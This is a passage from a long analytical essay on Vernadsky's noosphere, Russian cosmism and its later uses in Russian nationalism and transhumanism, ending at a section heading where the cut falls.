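Vernadsky's evidence that thought had become a geological force came mostly from chemistry. Metallic iron is rare in nature because iron readily combines with oxygen, yet industry was making billions of tonnes of it. He wrote that metallic aluminium had never existed on Earth before people produced it, though mineralogists have since found a few natural specks. Chemists had also made countless new compounds, which he called "cultural" minerals. Beyond chemistry, he mentioned new breeds of plants and animals, and changes to the air, rivers and coastal seas. He wanted people to protect the wealth of the seas for future generations.

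Later estimates support Vernadsky. In *V. Vernadsky's Noosphere*, written in the early 1990s, F. T. Yanshina reported that the world's mines and quarries extract nearly twice as much rock each year as volcanoes bring up in lava and ash. In 2020 Emily Elhacham and colleagues estimated in *Nature* that the things people have made, mostly buildings and roads, had come to weigh about as much as all living things, not counting the water in them.

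Vernadsky wrote that people were changing the planet's chemistry consciously "and even more so, unconsciously". He therefore counted effects that no one had reasoned about, such as polluted estuaries, as signs of the noosphere, or sphere of reason. This makes sense if the noosphere is the region that science and industry affect, but not if it is a region that reason governs.

### Food without other organisms

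Green plants and some bacteria are *autotrophs*, which build their bodies from air, water and minerals. Animals are *heterotrophs* and must eat other organisms or their products. In 1925 Vernadsky published an essay in French, "The Autotrophy of Humanity", which proposed that people could join the autotrophs by learning to synthesise their food. Aksenov (2023), in *Vernadsky on the Autotrophy of Man as a Sign of His Evolution*, notes that the essay did not appear in Russian for another fifteen years.

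Unlike Fedorov and Tsiolkovsky, who wanted bodies that could live on light, Vernadsky would have left the body as it was and had factories make food from carbon dioxide, water and minerals, using energy from sunlight, tides or radioactive atoms. He hoped this would end hunger. He also thought it would be a major event in the history of life, because animals had always depended on plants and humans no longer would.

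Industry can already make some food without using other organisms. Chemists can join hydrogen and carbon monoxide into long chains of carbon atoms, turn these into fatty acids and combine the acids with glycerol to make fat. A German factory produced edible fat from coal in this way during the Second World War. Sugars and proteins are harder to make because their building blocks come in mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed, and the human body can mostly use only one of the two. Ordinary chemical reactions produce equal amounts of both, while organisms make almost entirely one form. Vernadsky regarded this preference as the most characteristic property of living matter. Companies that now make protein from carbon dioxide and hydrogen avoid the problem by using bacteria, but people still depend on another organism.

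Autotrophy for eight billion people is conceivable, but it would also require an enormous expansion of the power supply. Each person needs about 2,500 kilocalories a day, or a steady 120 watts, which adds up to nearly a million megawatts. If factories turned a fifth of their energy supply into food, they would use about five million megawatts, more than the world's entire electricity output today.

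Scientists still discuss the proposal. *Heuristic potential of V.I. Vernadsky's scientific heritage*, an article for the essay's centenary in 2025, presents it as a way to remove the conflict between society and the biosphere. Autotrophy could remove much of that conflict, since farming takes up nearly half of the world's habitable land and autotrophic people could return most of it to other species. But people would still mine metals and build cities, and they would have less practical reason to protect other species if they no longer ate them.

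### Paris, and Teilhard's different noosphere

Vernadsky lectured on geochemistry at the Sorbonne in 1922–23. Two Catholic thinkers in Paris knew of the lectures: Teilhard, a Jesuit priest and palaeontologist, and Le Roy, a mathematician and philosopher. Le Roy accepted Vernadsky's account of the biosphere, which supplied much of the science behind the noosphere, and in lectures in 1927 he named the biosphere's current stage the "noosphere". He said that he had reached the idea together with Teilhard, who later claimed to have invented the word. Vernadsky adopted it much later, and Yanshina found his first use of it in a September 1936 letter to his friend Boris Lichkov.

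Teilhard developed his own version of the noosphere in *The Phenomenon of Man*, which the Church did not allow him to publish and which appeared only after his death in 1955. He believed that matter becomes more conscious as it becomes more complex. Because the Earth is a globe of limited size, people spreading across it eventually meet, and their minds are forced into ever closer contact. Teilhard expected this convergence to end in the Omega Point, where all minds would unite without losing their separate personalities. He identified Omega with God, who already exists and draws evolution towards himself. He imagined that mind would finally leave its material planet behind.

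Grinevald and Rispoli describe Vernadsky's noosphere as a concrete material system in which people, their technology and the planet exchange matter and energy, with effects a geochemist can trace. Jasečková and Konvit (2021), in *Vernadského koncept noosféry a jeho pokračovanie*, likewise treat it as a transformed biosphere. Vernadsky doubted that religious or philosophical thought could bring about this transformation, and gave that role to science.

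Oldfield and Shaw place more weight on what Vernadsky and Teilhard shared, since both wanted to account for humanity within a scientific framework. This is fair to the two men's intentions, but measurements could show that Vernadsky had overestimated human effects on iron or seawater, while it is hard to think of any that would show whether minds are converging on Teilhard's Omega. Some transhumanists later adopted Teilhard's version of the noosphere, and Russian writers claimed Vernadsky as a cosmist.

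### When does the noosphere begin?

A geological stage ought to have a beginning, and Vernadsky gave several.

| Text | When the noosphere begins |
|---|---|
| Letter to Lichkov, 1936 | After the Pliocene epoch, when human thought first took hold of the biosphere |
| Speech to a geological congress, 1937 | It is already here, because humanity has now embraced the whole Earth |
| *Scientific Thought as a Planetary Phenomenon*, 1936–38 | The biosphere is turning into it in the twentieth century |
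| Essay of 1943 | "We are entering" it, and its possibilities may begin to flower in our grandchildren's time |

The geologist Bychkov (2021), in *The transition of the biosphere into the noösphere*, finds that Vernadsky wrote about the noosphere sometimes in the present tense and sometimes in the future, and connected its origin in some places with the first humans and in others with industry. Bychkov concludes that Vernadsky left no complete and consistent account of it.

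A gradual change would explain some of this. Bychkov compares it to what physicists call a second-order phase transition. When hot iron cools and becomes magnetic, its magnetism grows smoothly from zero, whereas ice melts abruptly, with solid and liquid existing side by side. Human influence on the planet may have grown smoothly too, from fires and hunting to farming and then industry. This is only an analogy, since Bychkov's brief abstract does not identify a quantity that behaves like the magnetism. Geologists have had the same trouble dating the Anthropocene, a proposed epoch of human influence on the Earth. Its supporters have dated its start to early farming, the steam engine or the nuclear tests of the 1950s, and in 2024 the responsible committee voted against making it an official epoch.

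Vernadsky's dates for the noosphere also differ because he used the word in two senses. In one, human thought affects the planet, which it has done at least since people began to burn forests to improve their hunting. In the other, humanity rebuilds the planet rationally and for the common good, which has never happened. Because he used one word for both, he could describe something people had never done as if it were already happening.

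### The conditions

Vernadsky never listed the conditions the noosphere requires, but Yanshina collected twelve from remarks scattered through his work. The historian Gildo Magalhães gives the same twelve in his introduction to *O Pensamento científico como fenômeno planetário* (Vernadsky, 2017), a Portuguese translation of the first chapter of Vernadsky's unfinished book.

Half of the conditions for the noosphere concern humanity's power and reach. People must settle the whole planet, transform communication and trade, form closer political ties between states, outweigh other geological forces in the biosphere, expand into space and find new sources of energy. The rest concern how people live. People must also treat all races and religions as equal, give ordinary people a greater say in politics, free scientific thought from religious, philosophical and political pressure, end hunger and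 poverty, transform nature rationally to meet human needs, and abolish war.

Yanshina judged that people had met nearly all of Vernadsky's conditions about power and were making progress on many of the others. She considered the energy condition entirely fulfilled as of August 1945, when atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, though the bombings evidently violated another of his conditions.

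Vernadsky gave the freedom of science a special place in his argument because, if scientific thought creates the noosphere, a government that tells scientists what to conclude is obstructing it. He lived under such a government, and even in his 1943 essay he complained in a footnote that the Academy of Sciences had cut its work on the history of knowledge to a minimum. The geneticist Nikolai Vavilov had died in a Soviet prison that January. Freedom probably helps science over the long run, because scientists correct errors by disagreeing with one another. But the Soviet Union dammed great rivers and built nuclear weapons without that freedom. An unfree society can therefore become a geological force, though a good noosphere, or perhaps a lasting one, requires free science.

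### From "can" to "must"

In his 1943 essay, Vernadsky moved directly from a factual claim to a value judgement. He stated that in the noosphere man becomes a large-scale geological force for the first time, and then that man "can and must rebuild the province of his life by his work and thought". Steel, aluminium and synthetic chemicals are good evidence that man can do this, but Vernadsky gave no separate argument that he must.

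A sympathetic reader could take "must" as practical advice that people who are going to change the planet anyway should do it deliberately. Vernadsky did warn that humanity has an immense future only if it does not use its brain for self-destruction. But following this advice would often mean leaving things alone rather than rebuilding them, and it doesn't settle whose interests should come first.

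Vernadsky argued that people should rebuild the biosphere in the interests of "freely thinking humanity as a single totality". He tried to base this on biology. All human beings belong to one species with a common ancestry, and from this he inferred their "unity and equality", which he called a law of nature. He wrote that anyone who opposed this law would suffer for it, and that in a war as great as the one then under way, the side that followed it would win. His belief in equality set him apart from Tsiolkovsky, who had ranked the races.

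Even so, the biology does not establish equality. People within every family differ in strength and intelligence yet have equal rights, and they would keep those rights if biologists discovered larger differences. Calling equality a law of nature doesn't help either, because people can violate it, whereas nothing can disobey gravity. Vernadsky said he meant an empirical generalisation of the sort that chemists use, but one war is weak evidence for it, and European empires had ruled other peoples as inferiors for centuries. He could be too quick to treat a belief as an established generalisation, as when he wrote in the same essay that the existence of life on Venus and Mars was beyond doubt.

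Vernadsky's optimism also conflicts with his view of human choice. In a 1938 passage that Oldfield and Shaw quote, he described science's reshaping of the biosphere as a natural process independent of human will. Five years later he wrote of the future, "It is in our hands." Both statements could be true if evolution has made human power unavoidable but people choose how to use it. In that case, no law of nature guarantees that they will use it well, and his claim that democratic ideals are "in tune" with geological processes expresses a hope.

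*V.I. Vernadsky's noosphere idea* traces this ambiguity to the way Vernadsky wrote his unfinished book. He meant the noosphere as a scientific concept and left its meaning incomplete, as scientists often do with a new term, and readers have filled the gap with philosophy.

### Two test planets

A planet could match Vernadsky's description of the noosphere but fail his conditions for it. Suppose its rulers understand the climate thoroughly and heat it on purpose, because they own the only cool land and can charge everyone else to live there. Forests die and millions of people starve. Scientific thought is the main force acting on the surface, so the planet matches the description. Oldfield and Shaw accept this consequence. In their reading, the noosphere gives humanity the leading geological role without determining how humanity will act in that role, so harmony with nature does not have to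 follow. But the planet fails Vernadsky's conditions, because its people are hungry and unequal and nobody has transformed nature to meet their needs.

Vernadsky's defenders have not always separated the noosphere as a description of the world from the noosphere as an ideal. In 1990 the philosopher Vladimir Kutyrev called it a utopia that mixes facts with values and resembles earlier dreams of paradise, including communism. Yanshina replied that he had confused Vernadsky's idea with the one in Soviet dictionaries. In her view the noosphere is just the biosphere as human reason has altered it, "with all the positive and negative consequences". That definition would be a good reply on its own, but she also defended the twelve conditions for the noosphere, which include the end of war. A state of the world that requires peace and equality is not a neutral description. Kutyrev was right that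 the theory mixes facts with values, although it could still be right about the facts.

Vernadsky's theory can easily accommodate a planet run well by nonhuman reasoning beings with a flourishing science, if they evolved there. According to Oldfield and Shaw, he linked cultural energy to the mental development of organisms in general, though only scientific reason could complete the change to a noosphere. In the unfinished book, he also described *Homo sapiens* as an intermediate link in a long evolutionary chain, with better thinkers to come.

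Machines are harder to place in the noosphere because Vernadsky defined living matter by descent from earlier living bodies, which would exclude a thinking machine. Grinevald and Rispoli argue that his noosphere joins people, their instruments and the planet into one inseparable system, which would include machines as long as people were still part of it. If people died out and their machines kept the forests healthy, the planet's chemistry would still reflect the effects of scientific thought. Vernadsky did not consider this possibility, and readers could reasonably disagree about whether to extend his description to cover it.

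Vernadsky wanted people to rebuild the biosphere in humanity's interest and to have a growing say in politics. A planet without human beings would not meet this aim, and neither would one where wise guardians fed them and decided everything for them. Someone who thinks that better minds should replace humans can draw on his account of evolution, but needs a separate argument that the replacement would be good.

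### Was his optimism justified?

Vernadsky finished his essay in December 1943, when the German army was retreating and he had good reason to expect victory. He had seen both world wars and had long foreseen the danger of atomic weapons, so he knew what science could do. He was still confident, mainly because he believed that the growth of knowledge would also unite people.

Recent scholars disagree about whether Vernadsky's expectations have been met. Belousov (2021), in *Universal (Planetary) Identity as a Problem of Contemporary Noospherology*, writes that the present ecological situation contradicts them, and that humanity would need a shared planetary identity to reconcile its conflicting aims. Aksenov (2021), in *V. I. Vernadsky*, argues that the rule of the scientific mind is already a real practice, and connects it with the United Nations Sustainable Development Goals, adopted in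 2015. But in 2024 the United Nations reported that only 17 per cent of the targets it could assess were on track. Aksenov's evidence shows that governments can agree on a plan for the whole planet, which was not possible in Vernadsky's time, but not that science decides what they do.

Bychkov suggests comparing Vernadsky's forecast with *The Limits to Growth* (1972), in which Donella Meadows and colleagues used a computer to model population, food, industry, resources and pollution. If growth continued as before, their model produced a collapse during the twenty-first century. Better technology alone usually only delayed the collapse, because growth in one part of the model created a shortage or more pollution in another. Critics have long complained that the model gave too little weight to how well prices and inventions relieve shortages, and it was never meant as an exact prediction. But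 it described how knowledge and industry could grow while the people who depend on them became worse off, which Vernadsky's optimistic forecast did not.

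## How the ideas survived in Russia and how "cosmism" got its name

Vernadsky died in 1945, about twenty-five years before the phrase "Russian cosmism" first appeared in print. Fedorov never used the word "cosmist". Tsiolkovsky called himself a "biocosmist", according to the writer Lev Kassil, but he belonged to no movement of that name. Historians disagree about whether the phrase "Russian cosmism" described an existing tradition or created one.

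*The Russian Cosmists* (Young, 2012) traces cosmism from Fedorov through his disciples and the revolutionary poets of the 1920s to the museums and immortalists of today. An essay in e-flux also names Fedorov as the founder of a trend that later split into scientific and religious branches. Hagemeister disagrees in *The New Age of Russia* (Menzel, Hagemeister and Rosenthal, 2012), calling Russian cosmism a typical "invention of a tradition", the historians' term for something recent that people present as old. Siddiqi agrees with Hagemeister that later writers turned scattered thinkers into a lineage, mostly by pointing out similarities between their texts.

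Similar ideas are weak evidence of a tradition when the writers shared a setting. To show a tradition, one needs signs that a thinker had read or met an earlier one and taken ideas from him.

### Did Fedorov teach Tsiolkovsky?

Fedorov wanted to settle the resurrected in space, and Tsiolkovsky worked out how a rocket could get there. If Fedorov, a librarian, taught Tsiolkovsky as a boy, the Soviet space programme can be traced back to a religious philosopher. The British documentary maker George Carey drew this conclusion in 2011, writing that Fedorov set Russians on course for Yuri Gagarin's flight. *No Man's Space* (Simakova, 2016) repeats the story that the two men talked for hours.

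Siddiqi allows only that Fedorov and Tsiolkovsky might have met, and traces how the story grew. In his autobiography, printed in 1939, Tsiolkovsky recalled a librarian who gave his salary to the poor. He guessed that the man had wanted to help him too, but said he himself had been too shy to accept. The claim that Fedorov directed him towards space travel probably began with an article that Viktor Shklovsky published in a literary newspaper in 1971. By then, almost a century after the supposed conversations, Soviet cosmonauts had made Tsiolkovsky a national hero.

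Another late witness contradicts the story of an apprenticeship in the 1870s. The journalist Konstantin Altaisky claimed in the 1960s that Tsiolkovsky had told him he first heard of Fedorov's ideas about ten years after they were published. Altaisky did not make clear which volume he meant, but even the first came out in 1906, so by his account Tsiolkovsky learned of the ideas long after his 1903 rocket paper. Altaisky was writing from memory thirty years later, however, and may be unreliable.

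The next supposed link, between Tsiolkovsky's philosophy and the engineers who built the rockets, is no stronger. They called him a genius and quoted his mathematics, but Siddiqi finds no sign that they had read about his happy atoms. Valentin Glushko, who designed the engines that carried Gagarin into orbit, credited his interest in spaceflight to *Interplanetary Travels*, a popular book by Yakov Perelman. In the 1990s, veterans of the space programme published hundreds of memoirs, many of them harshly critical of the Soviet state. By then the veterans had no obvious reason to hide a mystical motive, but none of them hinted at one.

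Hagemeister believes that esoteric hopes of redemption drove Tsiolkovsky's technical research, while Siddiqi points out that Tsiolkovsky explained his reasons for going into space nearly twenty years after laying out the mathematics. The dates mostly support Siddiqi, but in 1911, in a continuation of the rocket paper, Tsiolkovsky was already writing that humanity would advance for ever and achieve immortality. He therefore had these hopes during the later part of the rocket work, but nobody has shown that they led him to begin it.

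### Fedorov's followers

Some people did read Fedorov and openly follow him. The most active in the 1920s was Alexander Gorsky, a Moscow poet and musicologist who published a small book about Fedorov and kept in touch with a circle of people interested in immortality, and often in theosophy too. Nikolai Setnitsky spread Fedorov's ideas among Russian exiles in Harbin, in Manchuria. According to Marlène Laruelle, another contributor to *The New Age of Russia*, these ideas also reached émigrés in Paris who hoped to reconcile Russian tradition with the Soviet state.

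The novelist Maxim Gorky admired Fedorov's hostility to death, though he did not believe that people could abolish it. He repeated to Mikhail Kalinin, the nominal head of the Soviet state, Fedorov's saying that freedom without command over nature is like freeing the peasants without giving them land. The newspaper *Izvestiia* reported this in 1928 in a short piece for Fedorov's centenary. Such mentions were rare. Siddiqi finds no major work of the 1920s that seriously considered the common task, although the authorities still tolerated much mysticism in print.

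This small following is the best evidence for a continuous tradition, but it included neither Tsiolkovsky nor Vernadsky.

### The Biocosmists

The poet and anarchist Alexander Svyatogor organised the Biocosmists in about 1920. They declared that human beings had a right to exist for ever and to move freely through space. Their programme put personal immortality first, space travel second and the resurrection of the dead third. They briefly published two journals, *Biokosmist* and *Bessmertie* ("Immortality"), filled mostly with poems against death. When Lenin died in January 1924, they announced that they would begin work on resurrecting him.

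The Biocosmists kept Fedorov's belief that death is a physical problem which science can solve, even for people who have already died. They dropped God, the tsar and the debt to one's ancestors. They also replaced his duty with rights, and because a person may decline to use a right, they had an easier answer than Fedorov to someone who wanted to die or to stay dead. But a right to immortality demands much more of other people than a right not to be killed. Someone would have to do the research and supply the treatment, and the Biocosmists, as anarchists, could not ask a state to force anyone to do it.

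The Biocosmists planned to achieve immortality before resurrecting the dead, which would have troubled Fedorov even more. He thought it shameful for the living to accept endless life while their parents lay dead. The Biocosmists could have replied that scientists who no longer died would have longer to work on resurrection. This reply is sensible if the immortals keep doing that work, but the rights in the programme did not oblige them to.

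It is unclear how much Fedorov influenced the Biocosmists. Young discusses them among Fedorov's followers, but Siddiqi writes that the seekers of immortality outside Gorsky's circle never cited Fedorov as a direct influence. The Biocosmists had probably heard of his ideas at second hand, since raising the dead by science is such an unusual goal, but this is a guess.

Some accounts exaggerate the Biocosmists' prominence. The historian James Andrews wrote that Tsiolkovsky joined a circle of Biocosmists that included Vernadsky and the philosopher Valerian Muravyov. Hagemeister replies that no such circle existed and describes the real Biocosmists as "an ephemeral assortment of anarchists and poets".

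### Muravyov and the mastery of time

Muravyov (1885–1932), a former diplomat, took up Fedorov's project directly. In *Mastering Time* (1924), he proposed that people could learn to control time and that this should be the main purpose of organised labour.

Muravyov thought that time consisted of changes in things, so people who control how a group of things changes also control time within that group. For example, a chemist can split water into hydrogen and oxygen with an electric current and then burn the hydrogen in the oxygen to get water again. On Muravyov's view, the chemist has brought back a small part of the past. A human being is far more complicated, but if science could express a dead man's structure in a formula, people could restore him too. This would require combining the results of every science, and Hagemeister places Muravyov among several thinkers of the time who wanted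 a single "universal science" that would give command of the whole world.

Restoring an earlier arrangement differs from going back in time, because the laboratory clock has kept running and the chemist remembers splitting the water. Muravyov could answer that the water and the clock each have their own time, but the water's past is connected with everything around it. The current that split the water came from a power station that burned coal, and burning the hydrogen to form water again warmed the room. Reversing these changes would require more energy and cause further changes elsewhere, so people could repair parts of the past only by using up something in the present.

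With Muravyov's formula, descendants would not need to search the soil for their ancestors' particles, as they would under Fedorov's plan, because any atoms of the right kinds would do. But Fedorov's problem of duplicates would remain, since people could use the same formula twice. They would also have to discover the formula first, and nobody recorded the brain structure of people such as medieval peasants.

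### The missing half of Tsiolkovsky

The Soviet authorities sent Muravyov to the camps in 1929. They shot the Biocosmist Alexander Yaroslavsky in 1930 and arrested Svyatogor in 1937. Simakova reports that Svyatogor died in the camps. The police arrested people of every opinion in those years, so these cases do not prove that they were targeting cosmists. But few people remained who could pass the ideas on. Soviet encyclopedias still mentioned Fedorov in the 1940s and 1950s, though hardly anyone studied him.

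Tsiolkovsky was treated very differently. Shortly before his death he signed a letter to Stalin leaving his work on aviation and rockets to the Communist Party, though Hagemeister thinks others probably arranged the letter. After the Second World War, the Academy of Sciences saw the value of a self-taught Russian who had published on space rockets before his American and German rivals. Officials named streets and schools after him, and a huge monument went up in Moscow. Writers described him as a good communist, though he himself had admitted he was not one.

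The official portrait of Tsiolkovsky left out most of his philosophy. A 1959 magazine article called "Cosmonautics versus Religion" presented him as a pioneer of atheism, although he had reinterpreted the Gospels and believed that higher beings sent him signs in the sky. In 1970 the rocket designer Mikhail Tikhonravov gave a lecture on Tsiolkovsky's vision of the future, full of technical terms and equations. According to a footnote to the lecture, the reasons for settling space are in "unpublished manuscripts", but Tsiolkovsky had published many of those reasons himself in the booklets he printed in Kaluga.

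His admirers gradually brought the rest back. From 1966 they met every year in Kaluga for the Tsiolkovsky Readings, which combined hero-worship with a rare chance for mystics and other unconventional thinkers to speak in public. Over the following decades, participants presented more than 500 papers in the section on the philosophy of space alone. The poet Yevgeny Yevtushenko introduced the cosmic philosophy to a much wider audience in his novel *Wild Berries* (1981), and from the mid-1980s editors printed the essays together with unknown works from the archive. When Hagemeister attended the Readings in 1992, participants were passionately discussing the "radiant" beings that Tsiolkovsky had expected humans to become.

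### Ilyenkov and the dying universe

In the 1950s, while Soviet publishers were leaving out Tsiolkovsky's metaphysics, the Marxist philosopher Evald Ilyenkov (1924–1979) wrote a metaphysical essay of his own, *Cosmology of the Spirit* (Ilyenkov, 2017). In it, he proposed that thinking beings will one day destroy themselves to restart a dying universe. The essay was too speculative to publish in his lifetime and came out in Russian only at the end of the 1980s.

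Ilyenkov started with Spinoza's distinction between an attribute, which a substance always has, and a mode, which it may have or lack. He held that matter is infinite in space and time and produces thinking brains wherever conditions allow. He reasoned that there must therefore always be a brain somewhere, so thought is an attribute of matter as a whole. He also concluded, much like Tsiolkovsky, that every particle sooner or later forms part of a brain. But he did not believe that a particle feels or thinks by itself.

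Ilyenkov also claimed that nothing in nature can be higher than thought. If something stood above thought as life stands above chemistry, he reasoned, its laws would be beyond our understanding, and philosophy would have to admit an unknowable power much like God. This explains why he disliked the conclusion but doesn't show that it is false. Something can be beyond a creature's understanding without being divine, as algebra is beyond a dog's. He also ruled out only something of a higher kind than thought, so his argument leaves room for much better thinkers than human beings.

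He then turned to the "heat death" of the universe. Stars radiate energy into space, where it spreads out until it can no longer do any work. Ilyenkov argued that an infinitely old universe would have reached this state long ago. Since stars are still shining, he reasoned, some process must gather the scattered energy again. No one had found such a process. Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, had posed this problem in the nineteenth century.

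Ilyenkov suggested that thought is the missing process. Engels had expected the last people to freeze as the Sun cooled, but Ilyenkov, writing after the discovery of nuclear energy, thought they could make their own heat. He noticed that breaking up atomic nuclei releases far more energy than burning, which only breaks up molecules. He reasoned that if breaking up smaller structures always releases more energy, destroying the smallest ones might start a chain reaction that turned a whole region of cold matter into glowing gas. New stars, planets and eventually brains would form from the gas. No thinking being could survive the explosion, but Ilyenkov saw this death as repaying a debt to "Mother Nature".

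Ilyenkov's physics does not work. Burning a kilogram of coal releases about 3 × 10⁷ joules, and splitting a kilogram of uranium-235 releases about 8 × 10¹³. But Einstein's equation, E = mc², limits the energy from a kilogram of anything to 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, only about a thousand times more than fission. A universe near heat death also has as much energy as before, but spread too evenly to be useful, and an explosion would spread it further. Ilyenkov's argument, like Tsiolkovsky's, also requires the universe to be infinitely old. If it had a beginning, there is no need for a process that restarts it.

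Calling the explosion a sacrifice raises another problem. Ilyenkov wrote that matter passes through this cycle with "iron necessity", yet he also described beings who consciously accept death out of duty. If they can refuse, the rebirth of the universe is not guaranteed, and if they can't, it is hard to see why anyone should admire them for accepting. He might have said that beings advanced enough to cause the explosion would always understand why they should. But people often understand a duty without performing it, and here one group could decide for everyone else alive.

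Ilyenkov's essay resembles both Tsiolkovsky's plans for the cosmos and Fedorov's talk of debt, but it mentions neither man and cites Spinoza, Hegel, Engels and Lenin. A Soviet philosopher might have had reasons for not naming Fedorov, but the cited sources are enough to explain the essay. It illustrates how someone could arrive at "cosmist" ideas without belonging to a cosmist tradition.

### A name for the tradition

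Renata Galtseva used the phrase "Russian cosmism" in 1970 in an entry on Vernadsky for the Soviet *Philosophical Encyclopedia*. Siddiqi thinks this was probably its first appearance in print. That year Nikolai Gavryushin, a young philology graduate, gave a talk in Kaluga called "From the History of Russian Cosmism".

Svetlana Semenova, a specialist in French literature, did most to give the phrase "Russian cosmism" its present meaning. Filosofia's *Semenova, Svetlana* describes her as the first thinker after the war to popularise Fedorov's teaching. She began publishing articles about him in the late 1970s and helped prepare the 1982 Soviet selection of his writings. In 1993 she and Anastasia Gacheva edited *Russian Cosmism*, an anthology of philosophical texts. It gathered authors who had mostly worked separately under one title, which made it easy to assume that they had always belonged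 together.

Gavryushin, who had helped introduce the phrase "Russian cosmism", came to regret it. In a 1993 article he asked whether there had ever been a Russian cosmism, and called it a "Trojan horse" for theosophists, occultists and Christian heretics. His complaint was partly religious, since he wrote as an Orthodox philosopher, but whether Russian cosmism ever existed is a historical question that does not depend on his faith.

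The evidence supports Young's account for Fedorov's own followers and Hagemeister's for the larger group that includes Tsiolkovsky and Vernadsky. Historians often name a group of thinkers after their deaths, and reasonably so, but the name is not evidence that those thinkers influenced one another.

### Cosmism as a national idea

Some Russian officials took up cosmism soon after the Soviet Union collapsed. The Conversation reports that in 1994 Vladimir Rubanov, deputy secretary of the Russian Security Council and a former KGB analyst, proposed it as the basis of Russia's national identity. Lieutenant-General Alexey Savin, who ran a secret military unit that researched the paranormal, drew on Vernadsky's ideas to develop a science of the extraterrestrial world that he called "noocosmology".

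The Izborsky Club, a conservative think tank founded in 2012, has made the most use of the idea. It has about fifty members, including academics, politicians, clerics and former soldiers, and has received part of its money from the presidential administration. In November 2020 the club's journal devoted an issue to the opposition between cosmism and transhumanism. The issue described transhumanism as a Western attempt to free the individual from human nature by merging people with machines, and cosmism as a Russian quest to make humanity more spiritual, based on a literal reading of the biblical promise of resurrection.

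The club calls its ideology "technocratic traditionalism". It wants advanced technology without the liberal democracy that Western theorists expected to accompany economic development, and it admires Stalin's use of an authoritarian state to modernise the country. Cosmism is useful to the club because it seems to connect Orthodox Russia with the Soviet Union. The club's president, the novelist Alexander Prokhanov, speaks of "Cosmism-Leninism" and claims that Lenin's plans for industry came from the cosmists' teaching. But in 1992 the nationalist philosopher Alexander Dugin, who later joined the club, attacked cosmism as the occult "shadow ideology" of Soviet Marxism.

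The club's influence is hard to judge. The air force named a strategic bomber "Izborsk" in 2014, and Prokhanov showed a film about his "Russian dream" at the parliament in July 2019. The club was also close to Dmitry Rogozin when he headed the space agency Roscosmos, but he lost that post in 2022. In a 2019 speech, Valery Zorkin, president of the Constitutional Court, quoted Arseny Gulyga, a champion of cosmism, and suggested reading the constitution's words about a common destiny in the wider sense of "universal salvation". These examples show that powerful people know the club and like some of its language, but not that cosmism has changed what the government does.

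The nationalist reading has some basis in Fedorov. Laruelle shows that Fedorov expected Russia to lead the world to salvation, preferred autocracy to constitutional government and saw the empire's expansion across Asia as a sign that it would go on to conquer space. He also imagined a Christian army that would protect any people who asked for help. But he wanted salvation for everybody. He proposed a joint expedition with the British to the Pamir mountains, where he hoped to find humanity's common ancestors, and he looked forward to friendship with Germany. He also wanted soldiers to fight drought, which is hard to reconcile with naming a bomber after a club that promotes his ideas.

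The other supposed founders fit the club's programme even less well. Tsiolkovsky borrowed freely from German and French writers and wanted one government for the whole planet. Vernadsky was a liberal who believed in the equality of all peoples and complained about political control of science. Ilya Aleksandrov, in *The concept of Russian cosmism by Michael Hagemeister*, objects that Hagemeister makes cosmism too political, because its main thinkers shared no political programme and often held opposite views. This is a fair criticism of anyone who blames the cosmists for modern Russian nationalism, and equally of the Izborsky Club, which claims them as ancestors.

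## What modern transhumanism took from the cosmists

Journalists and transhumanists often trace modern transhumanism back to Fedorov. New Lines Magazine's *The Russian Ascetic Who Reached for Immortality* places the movement's "genesis" in Fedorov's bare room and adds that many transhumanists consider him their founding saint. Both claims could be true, but the second does not support the first, because transhumanists could have chosen him long after their movement began.

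When a later transhumanist's idea resembles a cosmist's, the transhumanist may have borrowed it, perhaps at second hand. They may instead have already held the idea and then named the cosmist as a forerunner. Or they may have arrived at it without any contact with the cosmist's work. Dates can rule out borrowing if they show that the transhumanist held the idea before encountering the cosmist's, but they cannot prove that borrowing took place.

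### Huxley and Teilhard

The British biologist Julian Huxley popularized the word "transhumanism" with a 1957 essay of that title. He argued that humanity could transcend itself as a species, and compared man to someone suddenly appointed managing director of evolution without being asked. His view is very close to the cosmists' belief that reason should take over from blind nature, but he could have reached it from biology and from his colleagues. J. B. S. Haldane had predicted in 1923 that people would grow babies outside the womb. In 1929 J. D. Bernal had imagined people living in hollow globes in space, with their brains kept alive in mechanical bodies.

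Huxley visited the Soviet Union in 1931 and could have heard of Fedorov or Tsiolkovsky there, but there is no known evidence that he did. His friendship with Teilhard is much better documented. They met in 1946, and Huxley wrote the introduction to the English edition of Teilhard's *The Phenomenon of Man* (1959). This friendship connects transhumanism with Vernadsky only indirectly, since Teilhard took geology from Vernadsky but not the Omega Point.

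Transhumanists could find a theory of universal resurrection without reading Fedorov. In *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), the physicist Frank Tipler borrowed Teilhard's term "Omega Point" for the final state of a collapsing universe. He argued that intelligent beings could perform unlimited calculations during the collapse and use them to simulate everyone who had ever lived. Four years later, astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which counts against a collapse.

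### Freezing the dead

Cryonics is the practice of storing people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future doctors can revive them. American cryonics began independently of Fedorov. Robert Ettinger, who launched the movement with *The Prospect of Immortality* (1964), credited the idea to a magazine story he had read as a boy, in which aliens revive a dead professor's brain in a mechanical body. His supporters froze the first man in 1967, fifteen years before the Soviet edition of Fedorov's selected writings appeared.

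Russian transhumanists founded the cryonics company KrioRus in 2005, when Fedorov's work was much easier to find. In *Knocking on Heaven's Door*, the futurist writer Giulio Prisco places Russia's cryonicists in the cosmist tradition, but he also describes the company's director, Danila Medvedev, as a strict materialist who makes no concessions to spirituality. He quotes Young's observation that such groups give Fedorov "a tip of the hat" without trying to defend or follow him. The method came from America, so KrioRus seems to have adopted Fedorov as a Russian ancestor rather than learned cryonics from him.

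Cryonics could partly solve Fedorov's problem of lost information, because a frozen brain may keep enough of its structure for someone to restore the person, though nobody knows whether it does. But cryonics can help only people whose bodies are preserved soon after death, which excludes Fedorov's own ancestors and nearly everyone else he wanted to bring back.

In 2011 Dmitry Itskov, a Russian media entrepreneur, announced the 2045 Initiative, a plan with four stages. By 2020 people would control robot bodies with their thoughts, and by 2025 surgeons would move a dying person's brain into an artificial body. By 2035 engineers would transfer the personality to an artificial brain, and by 2045 people would have bodies like holograms. People with brain implants have since moved robotic arms, but nobody has transplanted a human brain into a machine.

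Itskov may well have known of Fedorov, and his conferences on immortality and uploading belong to the Russian scene that Prisco calls cosmist. However, none of the four stages brings back the dead. They resemble Bernal's mechanical bodies more than Fedorov's common task.

### A borrowed name

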